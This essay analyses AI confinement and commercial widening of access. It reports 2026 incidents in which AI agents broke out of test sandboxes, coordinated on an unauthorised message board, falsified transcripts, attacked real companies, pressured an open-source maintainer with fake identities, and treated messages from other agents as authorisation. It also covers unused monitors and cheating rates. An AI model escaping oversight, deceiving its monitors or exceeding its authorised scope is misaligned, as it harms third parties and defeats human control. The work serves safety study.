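OpenAI let two staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spend six days at the company examining part of this. METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

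METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. The agents had already worked out the correct flags by cheating, but they believed the scorer would check how they had found them. It made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. OpenAI adds that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board.

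These agents were trying to pass a test, so they were much more like the game-playing system that Babcock and colleagues described than like the prisoner Vinge imagined, who was trying to get free. The breaches can be explained without supposing that the agents had any lasting wish to escape.

The number of agents probably mattered as much as their skill. METR says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them. Suppose each agent independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. With 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 86 per cent. If that agent could tell the others how, they could all get out. A developer who tests a box against one agent at a time would badly underestimate this risk.

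After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised the surrounding systems during the same kind of test. With the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT uses, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. In the example above, a hundredfold reduction would cut the chance of any escape from 86 per cent to about 2 per cent. The reduction is encouraging, but much of it presumably comes from instructions that make the agents less inclined to attack rather than from stronger confinement.

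OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag dangerous plans, but it hadn't run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be a little generous, because its investigators used their knowledge of the incident to make the monitors better at catching this sort of behaviour. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the staff who received the 27 June alert let the test continue.

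Falsified records also weakened monitoring here. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, making it look as though they had run a different command from the real one. All the falsification it saw was on a small scale. Still, Babcock and colleagues had said that a container must stop the system inside from altering the records used to judge it, and this container failed to do so.

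### Boxes that operators left open

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The tests belonged to Irregular, a company that builds and runs security evaluations for AI developers. Anthropic had told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

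Four of the runs involved the same real company, which had the same name as the fictional target. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it did not stop for that reason in any of them.

Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software online, where it stayed available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that this would be unacceptable if the internet was real, but it then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

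Anthropic notes that only the newest of the three models stopped, which is consistent with more advanced models behaving better. It also cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. That caution deserves more weight than the observation, because the models faced different scenarios and saw different evidence that their targets were real. Even the newest model had compromised a company before it stopped.

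These cases are weak evidence about whether strong systems can defeat a closed box, because the models went through an open path and used basic, well-known methods against the companies. They are better evidence about whether operators notice breaches. The earliest incident dates from April, and Anthropic found it only in July, when it went looking. The two organisations it had managed to contact hadn't noticed anything either.

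Falsely telling a system that it is in a simulation can also make an open box more dangerous. The operators have in effect assured the system that there are no real targets, so it has less reason to hold back when it encounters one. Anthropic thinks that clearly stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

### When the internet was on by design

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, also had an incident in July. It needs separate treatment because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so that they could download tools and work under conditions like those of a human attacker.

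AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some against real people. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21 per cent |
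| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3 per cent |
| The five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 per cent |

These shares shouldn't be treated as fixed properties of the models. Most of the actions came from one long line of activity by one agent, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the intended scope. Even if the runs had been independent, no incidents in 44 runs would be compatible with a true rate as high as 6.6 per cent.

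No agent escaped from AISI's sandbox or attacked AISI's own systems. The agents already had access to the open internet and used it in ways AISI hadn't meant to allow. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. But AISI concedes that it never specifically told the agents not to use the internet this way, because it hadn't been clear that models trained to behave well needed to be told.

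The activity began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July, when data left a test machine by an unusual route, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test in real time. It has since begun to build some, as well as finer controls on what agents can reach. On 1 October, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

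AISI says it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models but didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. The admission is useful because it shows that a boundary can become unsafe without changing.

### Do stronger systems break out more often?

AISI then built a simulation to see whether other models would do something similar. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack on software outside the test's scope in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, and no real systems were involved.

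The models rank as the confinement prediction would suggest, with the newest completing attacks most often. But the figures count only completed attacks, which depend both on how often a model tries and on how often it succeeds, and a difference in either could produce the same totals. If both models had tried in 30 per cent of runs, Sol would have succeeded in 21 per cent of its attempts and Astra in about 97 per cent. If both had instead succeeded in 60 per cent of their attempts, Sol would have tried in about a tenth of runs and Astra in about half. A developer would want to know whether skill or inclination to attack had grown, because more skill would be a problem for the box and more inclination would be a problem for motivation selection.

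According to AISI, the main limitation is that a model may notice signs of a simulation and behave differently. Astra might have attacked more freely because it recognised that nothing was real, or held back because it suspected a test. AISI thinks Astra might attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation, and the evidence doesn't support a much stronger conclusion.

OpenAI, by contrast, reports that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the software security company Socket, quotes a test in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did. The results may be compatible, because a model can respect a clear boundary in a test and cross one that looks ambiguous. However, even after AISI rewrote its instructions to say that only the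 listed local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally carried out a complete attack.

The clearest comparison of strength came in December from a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which AISI gave serious defences and no planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the network took five months to build and that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it was able to finish, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

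Here every model faced the same barriers, so differences in access can't explain the result. Twelve successes in 12 runs are good evidence that the true success rate in that setting is above about 78 per cent. The newer model also cost less, with a median of $168 a run compared with $429.

Zero Energy measures breaking in, though, and AISI had told the models to do it. The skills overlap heavily with those needed to break out, but a model that can defeat a barrier may not try to. The network also had no human defenders, and AISI had turned off one important protection for technical reasons, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). And a configuration error let the models start closer to their target than AISI had intended. AISI didn't know about this gap, even though it had spent five months building the network, its hardest, and outside experts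 had helped review the security.

### Talking to the gatekeeper

In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the agents got out through software or a connection that was already open. Yudkowsky's games had led many people to expect that a boxed system would escape by persuading someone to release it. One OpenAI agent did propose to the others on the message board that it write politely to a dataset's owner to ask for access, but another agent rejected the idea as going too far.

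AISI's July test came closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. A Mythos 5 agent tried to get harmful code into an open-source project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project and invented several identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the proposed change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

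Neither the maintainer's one refusal nor Yudkowsky's three wins shows whether people are secure. The maintainer also had an easier job than the gatekeepers in the games, who had to keep talking for two hours. Maintainers can ignore strangers, and checking other people's code is part of their work. AISI was not very reassured and said that only human vigilance had kept the agent from succeeding in several of the cases.

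There is now much better evidence on persuasion in general. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers preregistered their plans and compared AI systems with ordinary people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters who had competed at world championships. The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose the issues, did research beforehand, practised for hours and stood to win £1,000 bonuses.

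In the last experiment, people could give real money to Save the Children. The AI was more than three times as effective at raising donations as canvassers from a professional fundraising firm. So the effect extends to what people do, as well as what they say they believe.

But many people are already half willing to donate to a well-known charity. A gatekeeper's job, by contrast, is to refuse, and one who gives way may lose that job. The experiments show that AI systems can outdo skilled people at changing people's opinions and raising money, which makes the old worry more credible, but they don't measure how often a determined gatekeeper would give in.

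The researchers attribute the AI's advantage to how quickly it can produce large amounts of information. When they limited it to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. Earlier writers had recommended narrow channels partly to stop a system from charming its guards. The finding suggests that a much milder restriction than yes-or-no answers may help, at least when the guards have training.

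The most successful persuasion in the 2026 records was between machines. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and recognised in its written reasoning that the task didn't cover them. Another agent then posted a message that told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. In AISI's simulation, Astra often asked for permission before it attacked. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took that as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply probably wasn't written by a human.

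Babcock and colleagues worried about human gatekeepers. If developers use AI systems to guard other AI systems, they will also have to check whether the guards can tell if a message that sounds like an instruction from someone with authority really is one. Some of OpenAI's agents did not fail at this. They found the message board, described the activity there as unethical and declined to take part.

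### How many boxes held

These incidents are evidence only of failures. Judging confinement as a method also requires knowing how often a capable system tried to leave a closed box and couldn't. Three escapes would make boxing look strong if models had tried 10,000 times, but hopeless if they had tried four times. No developer has published the number of failed attempts, so the published incidents are compatible with any success rate between those two.

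Anthropic comes nearest to giving a breach rate, with six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the total covers runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and doesn't show how many included an attempt to get past a boundary that was really closed. In most of them, confinement may have held only because the model had no reason to look for a way out.

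AISI has also scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In OpenAI's July tests, the 1,200 agents on the message board were at most 6 per cent of the "tens of thousands" launched, if that phrase means at least 20,000. The other agents weren't necessarily well contained, since some may have finished their tasks without trouble and others may never have come across the board.

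AISI also measures cheating, which it defines as any prohibited or out-of-scope action that a model takes to reach the goal of a test. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested tried to cheat at least some of the time, with GPT-5.6 Sol trying in 12.6 per cent of tests. Many of those actions would have had nothing to do with leaving a sandbox, so the figure can't be used as the missing count of escape attempts. It does suggest that models try to break test rules often enough for the attempts to be counted.

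The number of breaches is also uncertain. Anthropic's cases went unnoticed for up to three months. After OpenAI's disclosure, testers searched their records and found more, and Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported in August that two independent testing organisations had new cases. The cluster of disclosures in July and August is therefore partly a result of these searches, and would have appeared even if breaches had occurred at a steady rate all year.

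Stronger models were also given harder tests and longer runs, and OpenAI says that the agents behind its incident used an extremely large amount of reasoning. Developers had trained some of them to work in teams, which OpenAI believes led to the unauthorised cooperation. If breaches become more common as models improve, some of the increase will be due to these changes in how developers use the models, though nobody yet knows how much.

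Outside investigators have seen only part of the record. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them so long that it had to analyse them with AI agents, which it said were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says the report notes every removal that mattered to its conclusions. METR's investigation did not extend to confirming OpenAI's own account. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to establish which safeguards were active and whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances.

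### Failing boxes or badly built ones

Anthropic describes its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the model's alignment. Someone could extend that view to all of the 2026 breaches. Anthropic and Irregular didn't check a connection, AISI left one open for convenience, and OpenAI kept a test running after an alert and didn't use monitors it already had. These mistakes all have familiar remedies, so on this view the breaches reflect errors by the people who build and run boxes and are little evidence of what a good box could do.

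Of the cases in the table, OpenAI's July incident comes closest to a breach of a properly tested boundary. OpenAI says it had tested and validated the sandbox. It had also just responded to one breach by blocking the weaknesses it knew of and removing the agents' access, but agents got out again about a day after the tests resumed.

A more cautious developer could have removed the software service beforehand, as OpenAI did afterwards. That would have closed the route the agents used, but it would also have limited them to software installed in advance, and a model without its usual tools may look less capable than it is. OpenAI had accepted a small opening to make the tests more useful, which is the trade-off that the early writers described.

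The sandbox was perhaps good enough for the models of a year or two earlier, much as AISI's open connection had been. In that sense, calling the sandbox badly built and saying that it failed describe the same event, because a software sandbox is good enough only while its builders find its mistakes before the system inside does.

The evidence therefore supports a limited form of the confinement prediction. By mid-2026, groups of agents well short of superintelligence could get out of an ordinary software box built by a leading developer, at least when it was poorly watched. The incidents don't show that such agents can get out of any box, because none involved a physically isolated machine or several barriers of very different kinds. A box that cut agents off from all shared services might have held.

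The most direct test would be to put successive models inside the same carefully built box, give them a reason to leave, and report every attempt, including failed ones. AISI's plans for Zero Energy would do part of this. Mathur reports that the next version will have stronger isolation and two starting positions, one inside the network and one outside, so that AISI can measure whether a model gets through the boundary separately from what it does afterwards.

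## How commercial use widened access

The erosion prediction is that owners will remove boundaries on purpose, because a system with more access is worth more to them. In most of the 2026 breaches, by contrast, AI systems crossed boundaries that their operators wanted to keep. The prediction dates from before anyone sold a general-purpose AI system, so the arguments for it drew mainly on trading, weapons and business.

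### Why owners might open the box

Sotala and Yampolskiy thought many owners of an oracle would want to turn it into an agent, because an agent would serve them better and the change would be fairly easy to make. One of their examples was high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, too fast for anyone to review each trade. Even investors with longer horizons gain from acting before their competitors, and a trading program improves by taking in more kinds of information. Sotala and Yampolskiy therefore expected traders to adopt most advances towards general AI quickly, leaving people little opportunity to check the programs' decisions.

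Sotala and Yampolskiy saw the same pressure in weapons. The US military hoped to move the operators of robotic weapons from "in the loop", where a person must order each potentially lethal action, to "on the loop", where a person supervises and can step in. Operators of some missile defences already had only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected autonomous systems to take over high-stakes decisions that must be made quickly against an opponent, which could include decisions in fraud detection and in running a company. Once one competitor hands over such decisions, the others may have little choice but to do the same.

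Vinge had made a more general argument about competition in 1993. He thought automation gave such an advantage in business, war and even art that banning it would only ensure that someone else got it first. He also thought that built-in rules strict enough to restrain a superhuman machine would make it less capable than a machine without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous machine.

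Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, noted that an established company might be slow to hand over control to an AI because a malfunction could do the company great harm. A start-up might take the risk to overtake it. Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost $440 million in 2012 through a software fault, and Sotala took this as a sign that some companies will accept such dangers if the potential profit is large enough. If anything, the example understates the problem, because Knight risked its own money, and a company has less reason to worry about losses that fall on other people.

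Profit isn't the only reason to release a system. In a later chapter, Sotala, in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, discussed five:

- economic benefit or pressure from competitors
- criminal or terrorist aims
- a belief that confining the system is wrong
- confidence that the system is safe
- desperation, for example when someone is dying and will accept a small chance of rescue

The erosion prediction concerns only economic benefit and competition. In practice, it may be hard to distinguish these from confidence that a system is safe, because a company that would profit from releasing the system also has a motive to believe it is safe.

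### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought advanced AI could remain a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to use or ignore. He said a tool and an agent both first calculate which action would do best by some measure. The tool then shows the result to a person, while the agent carries out the action. Programmers could separate the calculation from the action in nearly all the software he knew, so he expected tools to be the norm.

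Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replied that users want an AI to act for them. Someone who asks for directions wants to arrive, and an investor wants the profit more than the advice. Having a person approve each action also slows the process. If a program takes ten seconds to decide and a person takes another ten to approve the decision, removing the person halves the time. If the program becomes a hundred times faster, a decision takes 10.1 seconds with approval and 0.1 seconds without it, so removing the person makes the process 101 times faster. The owner therefore has more to gain from dropping the check as the AI gets faster.

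This matters a great deal in trading but little to someone booking a holiday, who can spare ten seconds to confirm the price. Gwern's other example is advanced chess, in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose between moves the programs suggested. From around 2007, by his account, players increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake. A person who approves actions may therefore add errors as well as delay.

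Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent than tools, because an agent can choose what to study, look things up and run experiments. Language models are mixed evidence for this. They learned most of what they know by predicting text that people had selected for them, which is closer to Karnofsky's idea of a tool. But developers later made them much more useful by letting them search the web and run code.

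He accepted that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the danger of many systems failing together could slow the change, but said that the pressure "will always be there". A single delay is therefore weak evidence against his argument. Stronger evidence would be companies choosing for years to sell only advice when they could profitably sell agents.

An owner can also give up control without widening a system's access. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe APACHE, an expert system that advised doctors. Earlier writers had worried that, as hospitals came to trust it, doctors would follow its recommendations automatically and find them increasingly hard to challenge. Following a system's advice can also protect an employee from blame. If doctors followed APACHE's advice automatically, it would in effect make the decisions, even though it still only gave advice.

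### Building a weak box and opening a sound one

Competition can lead a developer to build a weak box, because precautions take time and money, or lead an owner to open a box that works.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is a mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team can improve its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions. More teams or more hostility between them can increase the danger. More surprisingly, the danger also rises when teams know more about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a clear reason to skip precautions.

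Cheap, reliable confinement software would help with this, but it wouldn't stop an owner who wants to give the system access to customers' email. Discouraging that requires changing the owner's incentives, for example through liability, regulation or an agreement with competitors.

The two pressures can occur together, as they did when OpenAI left an opening in its test environment so that agents could install software.

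### Who gains and who pays

A simple example with invented numbers shows why a careful company might still choose more access than is good for everyone. Suppose the company can sell an AI system that only chats, one that can read web pages, or one with full access to its users' accounts.

| Access | Worth to the company | Company's expected losses | Company's net gain | Expected losses to others | Total |
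|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Web reading | 3 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Full account access | 10 | 4 | 6 | 8 | −2 |

The company chooses full access because it gains 6, although web reading has the best total. It considers the risk to itself, counting its own expected losses of 4, but doesn't bear the 8 that falls on other people.

If the law made the company pay a share s of other people's losses, web reading would earn it 2.5 − s and full access would earn it 6 − 8s. These are equal when s is one half, so a company that had to pay more than half of those losses would choose web reading, even if it didn't pay for all of them.

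Competition could undo this. If the company pays 60 per cent of the harm to others, it earns 1.9 from web reading and 1.2 from full access. Now suppose competitors with full access attract customers who want more than web reading, and the value of web reading to the company falls from 3 to 2 while full access is still worth 10. The company now earns only 0.9 from web reading, so it switches to full access.

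The example leaves out benefits to customers beyond the price they pay. If full access gave them an extra benefit of 4 and web reading gave them none, the total for full access would rise to 2, making it the best choice. So a company that widens access isn't necessarily doing harm. The erosion prediction is only that owners will widen access because they profit from it. In this example, they would do so whether or not everyone else was better off.

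### From a chat window to a computer

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, it could only converse. Over the next three years, developers gave their products many more tools.

| Date | Product | New access | Limits at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | Conversation with the public | No browsing |
| March 2023 | ChatGPT plugins | Web pages, code execution and outside services | The browser couldn't submit forms, and code couldn't reach the internet |
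| October 2024 | Computer use for Claude | The screen, mouse and keyboard of a computer that a customer provides | A public test, with extra monitoring of requests about elections |
| January 2025 | Operator | Websites, through a browser in which it could click and type | Only for US customers on the Pro plan |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | A browser, a terminal for running code, and connections to services such as Google Drive | Limited network access from the terminal, and permission required for important actions |

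The original ChatGPT had no information from after 2021, when its training data ended. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) gives user demand as one reason for adding plugins, which people had requested since ChatGPT's launch because they made many new uses possible. OpenAI also wanted to study the risks in real use. It faced competition too, and according to ETCentric's *OpenAI Adds Browser, Plug-In and API Support for ChatGPT* (2023), the new features put ChatGPT on a par with Microsoft's Bing.

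OpenAI acknowledged that plugins carried "significant new risks". Its testers had found that plugins released without safeguards could send fraudulent email or get around safety restrictions. It began the rollout with a small group of users and 12 outside companies, including Expedia and Instacart.

Not all of the new access lasted. In June 2023, the programmer and blogger Willison (2023) noted a report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought plugins hadn't yet found a real market. Willison used browsing and code execution every day, but hadn't kept using any of the plugins from other companies. This fits the erosion prediction quite well, because it assumes that owners provide access in response to what customers value.

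Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* describes a much broader kind of access. Earlier tools had to suit the model, but Claude could now operate the programs people already used. AI Agent Index's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)* dates the release to 22 October 2024. Anthropic's commercial reason was that a vast amount of modern work happens on computers. Claude wasn't very good at using computers at first, scoring 14.9 per cent on OSWorld, a test of using ordinary software on which people generally score 70 to 75 per cent.

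Operator followed three months later. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* reports that the model behind it scored 38.1 per cent on OSWorld, so models were also quickly getting better at using their new access. According to Axios' *OpenAI's new Operator will do web tasks for you* (2025), OpenAI said the product would save people time and create "new engagement opportunities for businesses". Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) criticised the demonstrations for covering tasks that were already easy without an agent, but described AI companies as racing to "free AI from the chat box".

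In July 2025, OpenAI made Operator part of ChatGPT agent, according to an update to its *Introducing Operator* (2025). OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) suggests asking the agent to brief users on client meetings in their calendars, or to plan a Japanese breakfast and buy the ingredients. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* lists the agent's browser, terminal and connections to outside data. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Transforms ChatGPT Into an AI Agent* quotes Altman as saying that "what people really wanted" was to have these abilities together.

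Process Excellence Network quotes OpenAI's statement that the agent's "overall risk profile is higher" because of its tools and the number of people who could use it. OpenAI did not claim that its safeguards cancelled out this added risk. The developers' stated reasons therefore support both parts of the erosion prediction. They widened access, largely because customers wanted it. Waiting for good evidence that the systems' motives were safe would have counted against the prediction, but they didn't wait.

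With the permission requests, a person still had to approve important actions. The protection depends on how carefully people read the requests. Someone who has approved fifty harmless actions may approve the next one without looking, much as doctors might have come to accept APACHE's advice.

### Agents inside companies

*The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The survey figure doesn't measure how much access those agents had, since it counts an agent that drafts replies for an employee to send the same way as one that sends them itself.

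The share of companies that reported any effect of AI on their operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the erosion prediction, in which owners widen access because they can see that it is profitable. Companies may be acting on expected profits or on a fear of falling behind. That fear would fit Vinge's argument about competition, but it would also mean that access can widen before anyone knows whether it is worth much.

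AI developers also use agents to build their next models. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but rating errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large increase. Anthropic had already reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May.

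OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", which could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the research priorities, and more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human help.

Internal use matters to the prediction because a system can't do much of a company's research without access to the company's code and computers. Developers have a reason to grant this access even if no customer asks for it, because it helps them build a better model sooner than their competitors. The most capable systems may get wide access inside the company before the public can use them.

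### The case for gradual release

Developers have a serious argument for widening access in stages, which is that testers can't anticipate everything real users and websites will do, and a small release limits the damage while the developer learns. OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. It releases a product to a limited group, watches what happens and improves the safeguards before offering it to more people. ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks* reports that OpenAI planned to wait until it was confident of Operator's "safety and usability at scale" before a wider release.

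Anthropic made a more specific argument for computer use. It judged that Claude 3.5 Sonnet still needed only its existing AI Safety Level 2 safeguards, and that computer use mainly made it easier for the model to apply skills it already had, widening access without adding much dangerous competence. It thought it better to introduce the feature then than to add it for the first time to a much more dangerous model, because it could start dealing with problems "before the stakes are too high". One such problem was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model in a web page or other material it reads.

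A commentator on the forum LessWrong, in *Claude Sonnet 3.5.1 and Haiku 3.5*, called this a safety argument from a major laboratory that "actually makes sense". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a feature has ten hidden flaws, each of which does 1 unit of damage if it appears while models are weak and 20 units if it appears once they are strong. If the developer waits for strong models, the ten flaws do 200 units of damage. If it releases the feature early and finds and fixes four of them, those four do 4 units and the other six later do 120, so the early release prevents 76 units of damage.

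The argument depends on strong models eventually getting the access. If they never did, early release would cause 4 units of damage and waiting would cause none. Early release may also make later access more likely, because customers build their work around a feature and object if the developer removes it. Sotala and Yampolskiy expected a similar dependence to make AI systems increasingly hard to replace.

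Lessons from weak models may also go out of date, as AISI's judgement about internet access did. Gradual release works best if a developer checks whether each new model should have the same access as earlier ones, and is willing to remove some of it.

### Promises and pauses

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes a commitment the company first made publicly in 2023 not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

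This is close to what Vinge predicted. One defense of the change is that if a single company stops, its competitors will build much the same systems anyway, perhaps with less care. But every company in the race can reason this way, and if they all do, none will stop first. The policy covered much more than access, so the change is better evidence that competition weakens safety commitments in general than that it loosens the confinement of AI systems in particular.

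Later that year, after the breaches, both companies did pause some of their work:

- OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success at tasks, for two weeks. This was training meant to prepare its latest models for release.
- It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's account of the period, says that this run restarted on 28 August.
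- Anthropic stopped its external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
- In late September, OpenAI said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models.

OpenAI announced the September pause after an agent in training had reached an outside chatbot without permission. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), linked the pause to incidents from the summer instead. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. The exact date and terms of the resumption are less clear, but AISI's December results for GPT-6.2 Astra came from a test that required extensive tool use, so OpenAI must have lifted or narrowed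 the pause by then.

Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. This is better evidence against the erosion prediction than the pauses in training, because OpenAI held back a new product it could presumably have sold.

Still, this falls well short of keeping capable systems tightly confined for years. The August pauses lasted weeks, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest training run. The pauses applied mainly to the developers' own training and testing, and did little to reduce the access that customers' agents already had.

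Self-interest alone could explain the pauses. A public breach brings investigations, angry customers and perhaps lawsuits, which increase the company's own expected losses. In the invented example, the company would replace full access with web reading if its own expected losses from full access rose from 4 to more than 7.5. Probably both self-interest and real concern for other people mattered. In either case, the companies showed that they could stop when the danger became obvious to them. It is harder to know whether they would have stopped before anything had gone wrong.

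### Was there a box to erode?

Most products gained wider access without their owners weakening a sound box, so the word "erosion" can mislead. ChatGPT had no browser in 2022, but OpenAI hadn't isolated it as a safety measure. It was a language model without tools, and as OpenAI explained in its post on plugins, such a model can only produce text. OpenAI had already built WebGPT, a research system that could read the web. Sotala had observed in 2016 that AI researchers used no confinement safeguards and that many of their systems were connected directly to the internet. He considered this reasonable because the systems were nowhere near general intelligence.

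ChatGPT offered the public unrestricted conversation from its first day, which early writers had considered dangerous. They were right about why access would widen but mostly wrong about the order of events, because they imagined a period of strict confinement before the commercial pressure began. In fact, access was widening for most of the history.

A few limits did erode. In 2023, OpenAI kept its browser from submitting forms because that would create more opportunities for security and safety problems, but less than two years later Operator could type and click on websites. OpenAI also blocked internet access for code that ChatGPT ran, calling this "the right initial tradeoff", yet ChatGPT agent's terminal had limited network access by July 2025. OpenAI had justified both fixed barriers on safety grounds, and later relied more on softer protections such as asking the user's permission.

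Even here, the word "initial" suggests OpenAI had always expected to loosen the limit. A planned change can be safer than a careless one if the developer decides beforehand what evidence would justify the change. In its 2023 post, OpenAI promised wider access as it learned more, but set no test the system would have to pass first.

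## What restrains systems that already have access

A box does little to restrain a system that can browse the web, run code and act through its user's accounts. Safety then depends mostly on how the developer trained the system to behave, and on rules about which requests it will carry out and for whom.

Early writers expected developers to eventually rely on an AI's motives. Bostrom considered capability control temporary at best, because people would have to master motivation selection unless they planned to keep a superintelligence locked up forever. Sotala and Yampolskiy saw confinement as a medium-term measure. For the long term, they preferred value learning, in which a machine works out what people value, and designs modelled on the human mind.

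### Early doubts about training by reward

None of them thought shaping motives would be easy. Danaher's *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* lists problems with each way of doing it. Rules are vague, and an exception that fixes one bad case leaves others. Moral theories have counterexamples, such as killing one patient to supply organs for five, which people intuitively reject but a machine might accept. A machine with modest, domestic goals is safe only if its idea of a small effect matches ours. Raising the intelligence of a human mind might magnify its flaws.

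In 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom thought it "probably unwise" to rely heavily on training AI by reward, although the method seems to let people reward behaviour they like instead of writing rules for it. Systems trained this way sometimes earned rewards in ways nobody intended. One program learning to ride a simulated bicycle went round in circles to earn the same reward repeatedly. Its programmers could switch it off and start again, but a superintelligent oracle that had learned the wrong goal might pursue it cleverly and resist correction.

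### How feedback training became standard

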